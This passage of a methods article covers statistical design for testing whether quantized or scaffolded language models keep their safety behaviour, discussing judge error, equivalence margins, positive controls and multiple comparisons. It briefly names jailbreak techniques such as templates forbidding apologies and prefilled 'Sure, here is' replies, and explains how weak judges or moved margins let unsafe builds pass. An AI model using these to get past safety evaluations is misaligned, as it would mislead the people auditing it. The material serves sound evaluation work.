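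The equivalence result is still informative about those prompts. Four discordant pairs in 953 limit the shift to 1.0 point. The set includes 485 general-knowledge and science questions. Even if all four discordant pairs were among the 468 safety prompts, the limit would be 2.0 points, within Kadadekar's 3-point margin. There is also reason to expect little change, because at temperature zero the full model should keep only tokens it would have chosen itself. Under the stricter acceptance rule, 90.7% of the replies were identical byte for byte.

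The results for single tasks are much weaker. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, contributes only 50 prompts, and even with no discordant pairs the limit there would be 5.8 points. Yet 25 of the 27 per-task comparisons passed at 3 points. The other two were on capability tasks where both versions scored 100%, and Kadadekar explains these failures by the collapse of the simple interval. (A perfect score on such tasks is surprising for models with at most 3 billion weights, so the scoring may also be at fault.)

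One equivalence result in a follow-up experiment is hard to reconcile with the size of the prompt set. After Kadadekar switched to a different 16-bit number format, one model's TruthfulQA score fell by 2.4 points, and the paper lists the two scores as equivalent within 3 points. If each answer is scored right or wrong, a 90% interval narrow enough to stay within that limit requires about 1,760 independent prompts.

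### An 8-bit cache that passes every test

Kadadekar also tested quantizing a model's cache instead of its weights. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens while the model writes, and a server can store it in an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) instead of 16 bits. In *Technical Report 149* (Kadadekar, 2026), self-published on the author's website, three small models answered the prompts of HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest with each kind of cache. All 12 combinations of model and test set passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin.

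The report also gives a pooled odds ratio, which for paired data is the number of changes in one direction divided by the number in the other. Its 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 1.70. Changes in one direction could be 70% more common than changes in the other, or less than half as common. (The first analysis produced a ratio above 3,400, because the program used the formula for two separate groups, in which the unchanged prompts dominate. Kadadekar found the mistake and documents it.)

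The wide interval and the 12 passes both arise because so few labels changed. The published figures imply 12 changes in one direction and 15 in the other among 3,537 pairs, a churn of 0.8%. The pooled shift is under 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval of about 0.24 points either side. The absolute change on these prompts is therefore very small, but 27 changed labels are too few to show whether one direction is more common.

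Several of the 12 passes are also weaker evidence than they appear. On StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, every model refused every prompt with either cache, so the report's bootstrap intervals for both have zero width. StrongREJECT's 313 prompts are enough for a 3-point margin, but JailbreakBench's 100 prompts can't rule out a change of up to 3.6 points at the 95% level the report uses. Each XSTest pass combines harmful and harmless prompts. On the harmless prompts alone, one model refused 2.1 points less often, and a 90% interval for that change extends to at least 3.6 points.

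Kadadekar gives minimum detectable effects of 14 to 28 points per combination, which seem to contradict the passes. These values match the formula 2.80 × √(p_d/n) with churn set to 100%, as if every label had changed. At the low churn actually observed, a test with about 400 prompts could detect a rise of roughly 2 points from near zero.

### Harder prompts and relative margins

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* shows how much an absolute margin can miss when compliance is rare. On plain harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B complied 1.6% of the time at 16 bits and 4.3% at 4 bits, with 17 labels moving toward compliance and 2 away. The difference is significant even after correction, but its 90% interval is about 1.4 to 3.9 points, so the 4-bit build would also pass an equivalence test at that paper's 5-point margin. A relative limit of 25% would have caught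 the change.

A relative limit is of little use when the original model never complies, because a quarter of zero is zero. Evaluators can then report a limit on the quantized build's own compliance rate instead. If the build complies with none of 313 requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its compliance rate for such requests.

Harder prompts produce more compliance, so more labels could change. The unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE complied with 46.6% of requests under the template that forbids apologies and disclaimers, compared with 7.6% of the plain versions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found the 18.4-point rise in this model under that template, and an evaluation with only plain prompts would have missed it. Another technique starts the model's reply with the first tokens of a compliant answer. With eight such tokens, the 16-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content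 on 18.0% of the requests, and the shift at 4 bits grew from 2.7 to 6.2 points.

A hard test can also hide a change. When the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B and the original model both had to begin their answers with "Sure, here is", the difference between them on jailbreak prompts fell from 10.3 points to 1.3 and was no longer significant. A prompt that nearly always works leaves little room to detect an increase in compliance. Moonlight-16B complied with 91.7% of requests under one template, so its rate could rise by at most 8.3 points. Evaluators should therefore choose prompts with which the original model complies sometimes but not nearly always, and should report results on plain requests separately, because results on jailbreaks don't carry over to them.

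### How judge error shrinks the shift

So far the calculations have treated the judge's labels as correct. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly compliant replies that it labels as compliant, and c its specificity, the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. If a build's true compliance rate is p, the judge will report

measured rate = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × p

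If the judge has the same s and c for both builds, the constant 1 − c drops out of the difference:

measured shift = (s + c − 1) × true shift

If a build's true compliance rate rises from 10% to 15%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.97 reports a rise from 8.2% to 10.8%, so the 5-point shift appears as 2.6 points. The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative, but a judge that misses this much is realistic. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the judge labelled 21.1% of one model's replies harmful, while humans labelled 38.3% harmful.

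With 500 prompts and 10% churn, this error cuts the power of a difference test for the 5-point shift from 94% to about 45%. More prompts would restore that power, but in an equivalence test with a 3-point margin they make the build more likely to pass, because its measured shift is inside the margin. The build is 5 points less safe and should almost never pass, yet it passes about 8% of the time with 500 prompts, 35% with 10,000 and 81% with 40,000. An evaluator who wants a build to pass can therefore benefit from a bad judge even in an equivalence test. If the judge labels every reply as a refusal, every build will be found equivalent to every other.

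With this judge, a measured margin of 3 points corresponds to a true margin of 5.8 points. To test a true margin of 3 points, the evaluators have to set the measured margin at 0.52 × 3, or 1.56 points. At 10% churn, that raises the number of prompts needed to establish equivalence from 950 to about 3,500.

Abbas and colleagues report figures for real judges, using 90 replies to AdvBench requests that two people labelled. The published recall, precision and counts are enough to calculate the shrinkage factor s + c − 1, which is the same whether the judge is used to detect compliance or refusals.

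| Judge | Looks for | Share of true cases found | Share of other replies correctly cleared | Factor | A true 5-point shift appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original keyword list | refusal | 33% | 84% | 0.18 | 0.9 points |
| Corrected keyword list | refusal | 80% | 80% | 0.60 | 3.0 points |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | harm | 57% | 73% | 0.30 | 1.5 points |
| WildGuard (7B) | refusal | 95% | 82% | 0.77 | 3.9 points |
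| WildGuard (7B) | harm | 81% | 90% | 0.71 | 3.6 points |

These factors are probably too pessimistic for ordinary replies, because the sample was deliberately chosen to include many on which the automatic judges disagreed and 20 of a kind that the original keyword list was known to miss. They still show how much depends on the judge. The original list failed partly because it contained only straight apostrophes, while one family of models writes "can't" and similar words with a curly one.

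### Error that differs between the builds

If the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on both builds, its errors can shrink a shift but can't create or reverse one. Error rates that differ between builds can create or reverse a shift. Suppose that true compliance is 10% for both builds, but quantization changes how the model words its refusals and the judge's specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.94. The measured rate then rises by 2.7 points although safety hasn't changed. Now suppose that true compliance rises from 10% to 15% while the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.54 and its specificity stays at 0.97. The measured rate is then 10.7% for both builds, so the evaluation misses a real loss of safety.

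A change in specificity matters most when nearly all replies are refusals. Losing one percentage point of specificity then adds almost one percentage point to the measured compliance rate.

Such differences can arise whenever compression changes a model's style. Abbas and colleagues searched for refusal keywords in only the first 200 characters of each response, so they missed refusals that came after a long preamble. If a quantized build writes longer preambles, this method will count more of its refusals as compliance. They also cite a study of a compressed cache in which keyword matching showed a drop in refusals but a classifier did not.

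### Correction with human labels

If the error rates are equal, the analyst can divide the measured shift and both ends of its interval by s + c − 1. Estimating s and c requires human labels, and sensitivity is hard to estimate when compliance is rare. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking a judge by hand on about 100 replies for each new attack or defence. If 5% of those replies comply, only five can be used to estimate sensitivity. Even with 50 compliant replies, if the judge finds 55% of them, the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 0.41 to 0.68. A measured shift of 2.6 points could then mean a true shift of 4.0 to 6.8 points, before counting the sampling error in the shift itself.

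Abbas and colleagues used a different correction. They sorted all 12,480 AdvBench replies into four groups according to the labels from the corrected keyword list and Llama Guard. They then used human labels to find the true rates of refusal and harmful compliance within each group, and weighted these rates by the size of each group at each precision. The keyword list had recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. After correction, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points.

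This correction made the shift smaller, but dividing by s + c − 1 always makes it larger. The two methods make different assumptions, and the choice between them can determine the result. Suppose a judge flags 10% of the original model's replies and 14% of the quantized model's. Suppose also that humans label a sample of the original model's replies and find that 80% of the flagged replies and 5% of the unflagged ones truly comply.

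| Assumption | Original's true rate | Quantized build's true rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flagged reply is equally likely to be compliant in both builds | 12.5% | 15.5% | +3.0 points |
| A compliant reply is equally likely to be flagged in both builds, and so is a refusal | 12.5% | 19.0% | +6.5 points |

If the judge is imperfect and true compliance has changed, the two assumptions can't both hold. The second seems more natural if quantization simply turns some refusals into ordinary compliant replies. Abbas and colleagues relied on an assumption of the first kind and calculated how wrong it would have to be to change their conclusion, which they call a tipping-point analysis. If the true rate of harmful compliance within each group were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits than at 16, their estimated rise would disappear, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. They estimated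 this difference from their labelled replies as +4.9 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +31.0, which is too wide to rule out either possibility.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by having people label replies from both builds in pairs. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* used this method. Without knowing which build had written which reply, its author labelled every pair in which the judge had called only one reply harmful, plus 25 random pairs from those it had called harmful twice and 25 from those it had called harmless twice. For Qwen2.5-3B, the 25 pairs called harmless twice represented 393 pairs, so a single real difference among the 25 moved the estimated shift by 2.8 points. Evaluators who want a precise correction need to label many more of the pairs in which the judge gives both replies the same verdict. By the rule of three, if people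 check 300 random pairs of this kind and find no real difference, at most about 1% of such pairs contain one.

Human labels also contain errors. The two annotators in the study by Abbas and colleagues had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38 before they resolved their disagreements (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The annotators for Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reached 0.93. An evaluator should set the rule for partial and cut-off replies before labelling starts.

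### An early warning about both problems

Beyer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that XSTest is also small. With 75 successful attacks in 150 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. In their case study, key results from OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, would have been inconclusive on the public test sets alone. Their case is now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the models it concerns.

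They also compared two judges, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, on more than 5 million replies. The success rates from the two judges differed by up to 24% depending on the model and up to 25% depending on the attack. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval around each rate but would not have reduced the difference between the judges.

In one example, they write that an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate 14 percentage points lower, 71% against 85%. The 85% comes from a run with a different chat template. With the same template, the 16-bit model's rate was 77%, so only 6 of the 14 points can be due to quantization.

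### Positive controls

Drug researchers have the same worry about trials that find no difference. An international guideline from 2000, ICH E10, uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Trials of antidepressants often lack it, and effective drugs frequently fail to beat a placebo in them. If such a trial compared only a new drug with an established one, the two could look equivalent because neither had shown any effect. Careless measurement makes this more likely because it makes differences between the groups harder to detect. A third group on placebo provides a check, since the trial must have been able to detect a difference if the established drug beats the placebo.

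The counterpart for a quantized model is a positive control, a build known to be less safe that goes through the same prompts, judge and analysis. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues effectively had one when they tested SafeStart, a fix that keeps all sub-networks running for the prompt and the first eight tokens. Without the fix, harmful compliance on three models rose by 6.6 to 18.4 points. With it, the change was between −0.6 and +1.3 points. The small changes are believable partly because the same pipeline detected the large ones.

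A control should produce a change about as large as the margin. Almost any evaluation will detect a badly damaged build, such as a 2-bit copy or a model with its refusals removed, so detecting one doesn't show that the evaluation could detect a small change. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of tool use in Polish rather than safety, tested a 7-billion-weight model on 67 tasks at several levels of compression. The 8-bit build solved 21 tasks that the 2-bit build failed, and the 2-bit build solved only one that the 8-bit build failed, a highly significant difference of 30 points. None of the reported comparisons among the 8-bit to 3-bit builds was significant. But the 8-bit and 3-bit builds differed on 15 of the 67 tasks, and with that much churn the minimum detectable effect is about 16 points. The evaluation could therefore detect the damage to the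 2-bit build but would have missed most shifts of 5 or 10 points.

A control with a large change is still worth running because it exposes a judge that labels everything as a refusal or a script that loads the original twice. To test sensitivity near the margin, evaluators can construct a control with a smaller change. They take the original's replies to 500 prompts, replace 25 refusals with compliant replies to the same prompts, and run the altered set through the judge and the analysis as if it came from a new build. This lowers the true refusal rate by exactly 5 points. On average, the measured shift will be 5 points multiplied by s + c − 1, so the control also estimates the judge's shrinkage factor. Repeating this with different prompts takes little work and makes the estimate more precise.

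The replacement replies could come from a copy of the model with its refusals removed, after a person has checked that the replies comply. These replies may be more blatant than the hesitant, partial compliance of a damaged build, in which case the control will make the judge look more accurate than it is. The control also doesn't test the software that runs the quantized build.

Builds with a scaled rounding error can fill that gap. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* used them to study causes, adding half or twice the 4-bit rounding error to the original weights. On jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by 5.8 points at half the error, 10.3 at the normal 4-bit error and 17.8 at twice the error. Results that scale with the error in this way are good evidence that an evaluation can detect changes of several sizes. However, the size of each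 behavioural change is not known in advance, so anyone building a new evaluation would have to establish it with human labels or a second judge.

An evaluation with just enough prompts to establish equivalence within its margin has about an 83% chance of detecting a control whose true shift equals that margin, assuming equal churn and an accurate judge. One missed control is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but repeated misses mean the evaluators can't rely on a null result for the quantized build. The control also has to fail the equivalence test. If it passes more than about 5% of the time, the evaluators should correct the judge or tighten the measured margin before they test anything else.

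## Analysing the results and reading the four possible outcomes

Once the positive control gives the expected result, the evaluators can compare the quantized build with the original by running a difference test and an equivalence test on the same labels. Each test can succeed or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

### The steps in order

1. Before running the quantized build, the evaluators write down the outcome, the margin, the number of prompts and every comparison they intend to make.
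2. They run both builds on all the prompts, count the changed labels in each direction, and calculate the shift and the churn.
3. They run the exact McNemar test for a difference and the two one-sided tests for equivalence. They run both, whatever the first one finds.
4. They report the shift and its 90% interval next to the margin.

The written plan also needs a rule for empty, cut-off and unreadable replies, because the choice of rule can change the sign of a result. Gringras studied scaffolds, which are software that wraps a model in extra steps, and counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe. Under that rule, one scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 1.6 points. Leaving out the unreadable answers turned the loss into a gain of 0.6 points. Gringras registered his plan publicly before collecting the data and published a log of his departures from it.

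Some of the replies whose labels changed are also worth reading, because they can reveal scoring errors. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two software frameworks. By reading raw outputs, he noticed that the scoring code mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer option, an error no significance test would have caught. Fixing the code reduced the gap to 15 points.

Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard: declare a margin, run the paired test at that margin, report the churn alongside the shift, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the results for each item. Readers can use the item-level results to check the other four lines. None of the 16 claims in his audit came with item-level results for the tasks it relied on, and five came with too little information for him to assess them numerically.

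Evaluators should also report the 95% interval, which roughly matches the difference test, but it can't replace the 90% interval. Singh illustrates his standard with two 4-bit builds whose accuracy differed by 0.58 points (95% interval −2.24 to +1.34), using a margin of 2 points. He points out that this interval doesn't settle whether the builds are equivalent. The 90% interval would end very close to −2, and a reader can't tell on which side.

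### Four invented results

The following evaluations all use harmful prompts and a margin of 3 points. The third column gives the number of prompts that moved from refusal to compliance, then the number that moved the other way.

| Outcome | Prompts | Changed labels | Shift | 90% interval | p-value, difference | p-value, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, not significant | 1,000 | 52 / 48 | +0.4 | −1.2 to +2.0 | 0.76 | 0.005 |
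| Inconclusive | 200 | 12 / 8 | +2.0 | −1.7 to +5.7 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Significant and equivalent | 5,000 | 290 / 210 | +1.6 | +0.9 to +2.3 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| Significant and worse than the margin | 1,000 | 80 / 30 | +5.0 | +3.3 to +6.7 | below 0.0001 | 0.97 |

With 52 labels changed in one direction and 48 in the other, the evaluators can claim that the build's harmful compliance rate is within 3 points of the original's on prompts like these. They can't claim that the build behaves identically, because 100 labels changed, or that the rates are equivalent within 2 points, because the interval ends at 2.04.

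The earlier 200-prompt evaluation doesn't support a claim that there was a shift or a claim that there was none. An accurate report would give the interval and say that the evaluation was too small to establish that the shift was within the margin.

The 5,000-prompt result often confuses people because both tests succeed. Quantization has made the build more compliant, but by less than the evaluators had decided would matter, and the report should include both findings.

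With 80 changes against 30, the whole interval lies above 3 points, so the evaluators can claim that the rise exceeds the margin, which is a stronger conclusion than failing the equivalence test. If the counts had been 65 and 35, the shift would have been 3.0 points, with a p-value of 0.004 and a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.6. The evaluators could then have concluded that the build was worse than the original, but not whether it was worse by more than the margin. One of the three inconclusive comparisons in *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* also had an interval that excluded zero.

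### A shift that is both significant and equivalent

Gringras provides a real example of both tests succeeding. He gave six leading models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers as safe or unsafe. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons step by step and can call simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers.

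ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. The loss was statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for three comparisons), but its 90% interval, 0.3 to 1.2 points, was within the 2-point margin for equivalence. The multi-agent scaffold also lowered the share by 0.8 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.4, so this loss was also significant but within the margin. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, far outside the margin.

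The two small losses are no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out Claude Opus 4.6. ReAct's loss also loses significance if the analysis treats the scaffolded and direct answers as unrelated samples. Even then, ReAct's 90% interval stays within 2 points, so the evidence that any loss is small on average is stronger than the evidence that there is one.

Gringras also tested each scaffold on each of the four test sets. In this table, a minus sign means fewer safe answers.

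| Test set | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3), equivalent | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7), equivalent | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3), equivalent | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusal) | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3), equivalent | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

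Only 4 of the 12 comparisons are equivalent. Six intervals lie entirely outside the margin (four are losses and two are gains), and the other two cross its edge. ReAct is equivalent when its results are pooled, but it loses 5.2 points on the set that measures refusal.

A shift outside the margin still needs an explanation. Map-reduce lowered scores partly because the sub-questions usually left out the multiple-choice options. When Gringras put the options back on 200 questions, four of the five models he tested recovered 40% to 91% of the loss, while Llama 4 recovered none. A quantized build that falls far outside the margin is worth checking in the same way.

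### After an inconclusive result

The simplest response is to publish the interval and stop. For a firmer answer at 10% churn, the evaluators need about 950 prompts in total if the true shift is zero, but 6,180 if it is 2 points. The 200-prompt evaluation observed a shift of 2 points, but its interval is too wide for this to be a reliable estimate of the true shift.

Evaluators can't simply add prompts until the build passes, because each extra test gives a bad build another chance to pass by luck. If a build's true rise equals the margin, a single test at the 5% level passes it at most 5% of the time. Testing at that level after each of two equal batches of prompts raises the chance of passing to about 8%, and testing after each of five equal batches raises it to about 13%.

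*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials that fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and uses a stricter threshold. The paper uses Pocock's version, in which the threshold is the same at every look. For an equivalence test with two equally spaced looks, each limit must be about 1.875 standard errors from the observed shift, instead of 1.645.

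If the evaluators plan to look at the results after 500 and 1,000 prompts, with 10% churn and a 3-point margin, they can declare equivalence at the first look only if the observed shift is within about 0.35 points of zero. This happens about one time in five when the true shift is zero. At the second look, the shift must be within 1.1 points of zero, compared with 1.4 if they had planned only one look. The overall chance of establishing equivalence is about 76%, down from 82% with a single look at 1,000 prompts, but some evaluations finish after half the prompts.

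For more complicated plans, simulation is easier than a formula. It involves generating thousands of artificial evaluations with an assumed shift and churn, applying the planned test to each, and counting how often the test succeeds. Card and colleagues describe this method for power calculations in general.

Arviv and colleagues report large savings, including an 80% reduction in cost when estimating a vision-language model's score to within 2.5 points. The savings will usually be smaller when evaluators want to establish equivalence, because they need a narrow interval even if the builds are identical. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that close models may need almost the full benchmark. Early stopping is more useful for catching serious damage, such as a 15-point rise in compliance, which will probably show up in the first batch.

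Arviv and colleagues list several stopping rules, one of which ends an evaluation when the difference falls within an equivalence margin. Evaluators should apply this rule to the adjusted interval, never to the observed difference alone. With 50 prompts and 10% churn, for example, a build that is truly 5 points worse will show an observed difference within 3 points of zero almost 30% of the time.

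Some methods allow evaluators to check the results after every prompt. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read price charts, uses e-values, which work like a running bet against the null hypothesis. To test for a rise in compliance, evaluators could start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1.2 whenever a label changes toward compliance and by 0.8 whenever one changes toward refusal. If the true shift is zero, the average multiplier is 1, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Evaluators can therefore stop and declare a rise as soon as the score reaches 20.

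The final score is about 2,700 with 80 changes against 30, about 410 with 290 against 210, and only 1.5 with 12 against 8. The guarantee fails when prompts are related, so evaluators who use several templates per request have to place one bet per request. Because these tests allow stopping at any time, they typically need more prompts than a test of fixed size.

If the plan didn't allow for an extension, the evaluators can run a new evaluation on fresh prompts and analyse it separately. They should report both results and use a stricter significance level for the second, such as 2.5%, because it is another attempt to pass.

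### Widening the margin afterwards

Widening the margin after seeing the interval is an easier way to turn an inconclusive result into a pass, but such a pass is no evidence that the shift is acceptable, because every evaluation passes at some margin. The 200-prompt evaluation, for example, does not pass with a margin of 3 points but would with a margin of 6.

Suppose a build is truly 3 points worse, and the evaluation has 500 prompts with 10% churn. An equivalence test with a 3-point margin passes this build at most 5% of the time. Evaluators who would switch to a 5-point margin after failing at 3 are in effect using a 5-point margin from the start, and they will call the build equivalent about 41% of the time.

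The evaluators can still report that the upper end of the interval is 5.7 points, but once they have seen where it ends, they can't set 6 points as the largest shift that doesn't matter.

### Why power calculated from the result adds nothing

Some researchers respond to a non-significant result by calculating the power the test would have had if the true shift equalled the observed one. If this "observed power" is high, they take the result as evidence of no effect. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment, and showed that observed power only restates the p-value.

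Let z be the observed shift divided by its standard error. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, using the normal approximation,

p-value = 2 × (1 − Φ(|z|))

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − |z|) + Φ(−1.96 − |z|)

The p-value and observed power both depend only on |z|, so each determines the other. When the p-value is 0.05, observed power is about 50%, and a larger p-value means lower observed power. A non-significant result in this test therefore can't have high observed power.

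Observed power can mislead badly. In the invented results, it is about 7% for the 1,000-prompt evaluation (52 changes against 48) and about 15% for the 200-prompt evaluation (12 against 8). Anyone who relied on it would trust the 200-prompt evaluation more, although only the 1,000-prompt evaluation established equivalence.

Power calculations can mislead more easily when they use a shift chosen for its importance instead of the observed one. Suppose 200 prompts produced 14 changes against 6. The p-value is 0.12, and the test had about 95% power to detect a rise of 8 points. Despite the high power, the data don't rule out a rise of 8 points, because the observed shift is 4 points and its 95% interval extends to 8.3. Hoenig and Heisey give a similar example and conclude that power calculations add no insight once a confidence interval is available. They recommend equivalence tests for anyone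 who wants a formal verdict.

Evaluators still need to calculate power or the minimum detectable effect before the evaluation, and readers can use the same formula to judge whether someone else's design was large enough. This calculation describes what the design was likely to detect, whereas the confidence interval also uses the observed results. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that observed power is usually uninformative for a single test, but argues that people wrongly cite Hoenig and Heisey's paper as ruling out every power calculation based on observed effects.

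### Why small tests exaggerate the shifts they detect

Small evaluations also tend to exaggerate any significant difference they find. Suppose the true rise is 2 points and an evaluation with 200 prompts has 20 discordant pairs. The exact test needs a split of at least 15 to 5 to reach significance, which is an observed rise of 5 points. Any significant rise in this evaluation is therefore at least 2.5 times the true rise.

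Only about 13% of such evaluations give a significant result. About one in 80 of those results has the wrong sign, and the observed shift averages 5.6 points, 2.8 times the true shift. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. With 80% power the ratio is only 1.12, so if the true rise is 2 points, a significant result from about 2,000 prompts would typically show a rise of about 2.2 points. The problem becomes serious when power falls below 50%.

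Whether a test counts as small depends on the size of the true effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents. Earlier research suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the difference were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

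Evaluators who plan a follow-up around an exaggerated shift will test too few prompts. With 10% churn, detecting a rise of 5.6 points takes about 250 prompts, but detecting the true rise of 2 points takes about 1,960. A follow-up with 250 prompts would probably miss the true rise, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the first result was a false alarm. Gelman and Carlin advise taking the assumed effect from outside the data. For a quantized build, it could come from the shifts measured in large evaluations of similar builds.

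In *More on my paper with John Carlin*, Gelman (2016) wrote that he recommends these calculations to others but wouldn't typically use them himself, because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original paper recommends them both before and after data collection. Selecting results because they are significant exaggerates the reported shifts whether or not evaluators do these calculations, but evaluators can largely avoid this by publishing every shift with its interval.

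### Several models and benchmarks

An evaluation of quantization usually covers more than one model and test set. If it includes 12 independent comparisons, each tested at the 5% level, and none of the builds has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Difference tests therefore need a correction for multiple comparisons.

Holm's method controls this risk. The evaluators sort the 12 p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.010, the first two pass because they are below 0.0042 and 0.0045. The third is above 0.005, so it and the remaining nine fail.

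The correction has to include every comparison the evaluators made, even those they don't report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared nine models on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, which gives 36 pairs. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The published accuracies suggest that all three would have been significant without the correction.

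The Holm correction for multiple comparisons makes harm harder to detect, so an evaluator who wants a clean result can get one by adding comparisons that nobody expected to show a change. With 12 comparisons, a test at the strictest Holm threshold needs about 75% more prompts to have the same power as an uncorrected test. Evaluators should choose the comparisons in advance and also publish the uncorrected p-values and intervals.

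A claim that all 12 comparisons are equivalent needs no correction for multiple testing. If even one true shift is as large as the margin, the claim is false, and the evaluators will make it only if that comparison wrongly passes its equivalence test. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other comparisons there are.

But, as with the joint claim about two outcomes, each additional comparison that has to pass lowers the chance that all of them will. If 12 independent tests each have 80% power, all 12 will pass only 7% of the time (0.8^12), even when nothing has changed. For an 80% chance that all pass, each needs about 98% power. This raises the constant in the sample size formula from 8.56 to about 16, so at 10% churn and a 3-point margin each comparison needs about 1,780 prompts instead of 950. Comparisons that share prompts or models tend to pass and fail together, so these figures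 are somewhat pessimistic.

The exemption doesn't cover a claim about which comparisons are equivalent. Someone who tests 12 comparisons and reports the four that passed has had 12 chances to declare equivalence wrongly. If we apply Holm's correction to Gringras's 12 equivalence tests, using p-values estimated from his intervals, three of the four passes survive. The fourth, ReAct on sycophancy, fails because its p-value of about 0.02 is too high.

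Pooling is attractive because it combines many small comparisons into one large one. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) compared how much accuracy quantized and 16-bit models lose when researchers steer their output, for example toward a particular sentiment. With a 3-point margin, every single-model result was inconclusive. Pooled over three models, the 8-bit difference was −1.0 points, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +0.7, which is inside the margin. The 4-bit interval ran from −6.7 to +3.3, so that result was still inconclusive.

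A pooled result describes an average, and individual models can be far from it. On Gringras's sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average over the models he had data for changed by 0.2 points, and its interval extended past the equivalence margin by less than 0.1 points. A few more questions might have established that map-reduce makes no difference on average, but that finding would not have helped anyone running either model. Quantization can also move different models in opposite directions.

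*Steering Under Compression* guards against this with a preregistered rule that a pooled estimate counts as a confirmed result only if the models agree closely enough. One condition is that I², the estimated share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than noise, is below 50%. The paper also calls its 8-bit result descriptive, because not all the planned comparisons were completed. With only three or four models, however, I² is very uncertain, so a low value is weak evidence that the models agree. Evaluators should show the individual shifts whatever the value of I², and a build that fails its own test shouldn't pass because others moved the opposite way.

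### Bayesian alternatives

Unlike the tests so far, Bayesian methods give the probability that a build's shift is within the margin, which is what most people want to know. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing which shifts seemed plausible before the evaluation, and combines it with the data to get the posterior distribution. The share of the posterior inside the margin is the probability that the shift is acceptably small. Bayesians call the range inside the margin the region of practical equivalence.

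Hoenig and Heisey find this approach philosophically attractive because it avoids several long-running disputes about p-values and intervals. It also lets analysts use what they know from similar builds, which helps when a safety test set has only a few hundred prompts. But the conclusion can depend heavily on the prior. For each of the four invented results, the table gives the probability that the true shift is within 3 points under three priors. The flat prior treats all shifts as equally plausible, and the other two are normal distributions centred on zero.

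| Changed labels | Flat prior | Standard deviation of 5 points | Standard deviation of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 / 48 of 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.6% | above 99.9% |
| 12 / 8 of 200 | 66% | 73% | 99.8% |
| 290 / 210 of 5,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 80 / 30 of 1,000 | 3% | 4% | 79% |

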